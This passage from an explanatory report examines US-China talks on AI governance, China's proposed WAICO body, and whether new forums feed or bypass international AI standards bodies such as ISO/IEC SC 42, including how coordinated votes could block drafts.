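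The third channel is between the two governments. After President Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026). *Scoop* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported that, before the talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks".

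China and the US held the first session of their AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under the new arrangement, since officials from the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the September session went ahead while Trump was publicly rejecting such guardrails.

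During Xi's visit to the United States later that month, the governments agreed on the November round, the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). On 17 November EconoTimes still described the next round as due. Linking AI to trade gives senior officials a regular reason to meet, but a quarrel over tariffs could then interrupt safety talks.

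### What each side wants, and what its critics suspect

Xi told the 2026 World AI Conference that AI should be a "symphony of global cooperation", not a solo performance by one country. He promised to offer people from developing countries 5,000 training places over five years and to give 30 countries access to a Chinese severe weather warning system. He also encouraged open-source development and called for a fair system of global governance (People's Daily, 2026).

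Critics suspect that China wants to write the international rules for AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* interprets WAICO as a sign that China is increasingly comfortable promoting non-Western aims for governance. Graylin describes a related suspicion that China wants to set standards and make developing countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding.

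The United States says it wants to protect national security, and its 2025 AI Action Plan calls for countering authoritarian influence on international standards. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the proposed alert system as a way to increase transparency between the two leading AI powers.

Xi calls the American approach an "overstretching" of national security. George Chen of the Washington consultancy The Asia Group told Ng and Chan that WAICO can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Its members include Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia, India, Israel and the Philippines. China can point to this exclusive American group when others criticise WAICO, which is formally open to all countries.

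Each side's actions give the other some grounds for suspicion. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips. The Graylin collection cites press reports from July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering limits on foreign access to the country's best models. Such limits would not fit well with Xi's appeal for openness.

Graylin thinks the critics are right about China's intentions, but that WAICO's programme could complement the UN's. The second claim has better evidence, because the training places are a public promise, while the plan to make other countries dependent is an inference. Even so, training can create dependence without anyone planning it, because officials who learn on Chinese systems may later prefer Chinese standards.

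### Do the new forums replace the standards bodies or feed them?

If the new forums were replacing ISO/IEC and the IEEE, countries would be taking their rules from somewhere else. The clearest cases in which AI texts or wording have moved between forums mostly suggest otherwise:

| Text | From | To | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management standard 42001 | ISO/IEC | Chinese national standards | No technical changes |
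| Federated learning guide | IEEE | ITU | Nothing, since the ITU only listed it as a reference |
| Frontier AI commitments | Seoul summit | Chinese industry alliance | The promise to stop if risks are too high disappeared |
| Wording on aligning strategies, rules and standards | Shanghai Cooperation Organization | WAICO | Very little |

Both technical texts came from ISO/IEC or the IEEE, while the other two rows concern political commitments and diplomatic language. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reports that the organization, whose members include China and Russia, used a similar phrase in September 2025. China probably brought the phrase to both. A Chinese-led forum did not supply the text of an international technical standard in any of these cases.

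South Korea has the clearest plan for feeding work into SC 42. In June 2026 its standards agency announced an alliance of five countries that will write joint drafts and submit them to SC 42, according to The Korea Times (2026). The alliance responds to a fear among medium-sized digital economies that Washington and Beijing will squeeze them out. A new SC 42 project needs at least five participating members to promise experts, so if all five countries are participating members, they can meet that condition without help from China or the United States. They would still need two thirds of the votes.

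The older bodies, ISO, IEC and the ITU, also pledged to cooperate on AI standards at a summit in Seoul in December 2025, according to ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*. This fits China's Action Plan, which names the same three organisations.

WAICO could support this system or compete with it. It could help members with little technical expertise adopt SC 42's standards and send experts to its working groups. Or it could recommend Chinese national standards to those members. SC 42 would carry on as before, but companies selling AI in those countries might have to follow Chinese requirements instead.

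WAICO's members could also coordinate their votes in ISO and IEC. National bodies outside SC 42 may vote on its late drafts, and a draft fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If all 49 participating members supported a draft and 17 other countries voted against it, 17 of the 66 votes, or nearly 26%, would be negative and the draft would fail. Those 17 countries could not pass a text of their own, because approval also requires two thirds of the participating members. Each would need full voting rights and technical reasons for objecting, which would be difficult for countries that have not followed the work. But a Chinese-led group that could block drafts would have more power over international AI standards than China has with its single vote.
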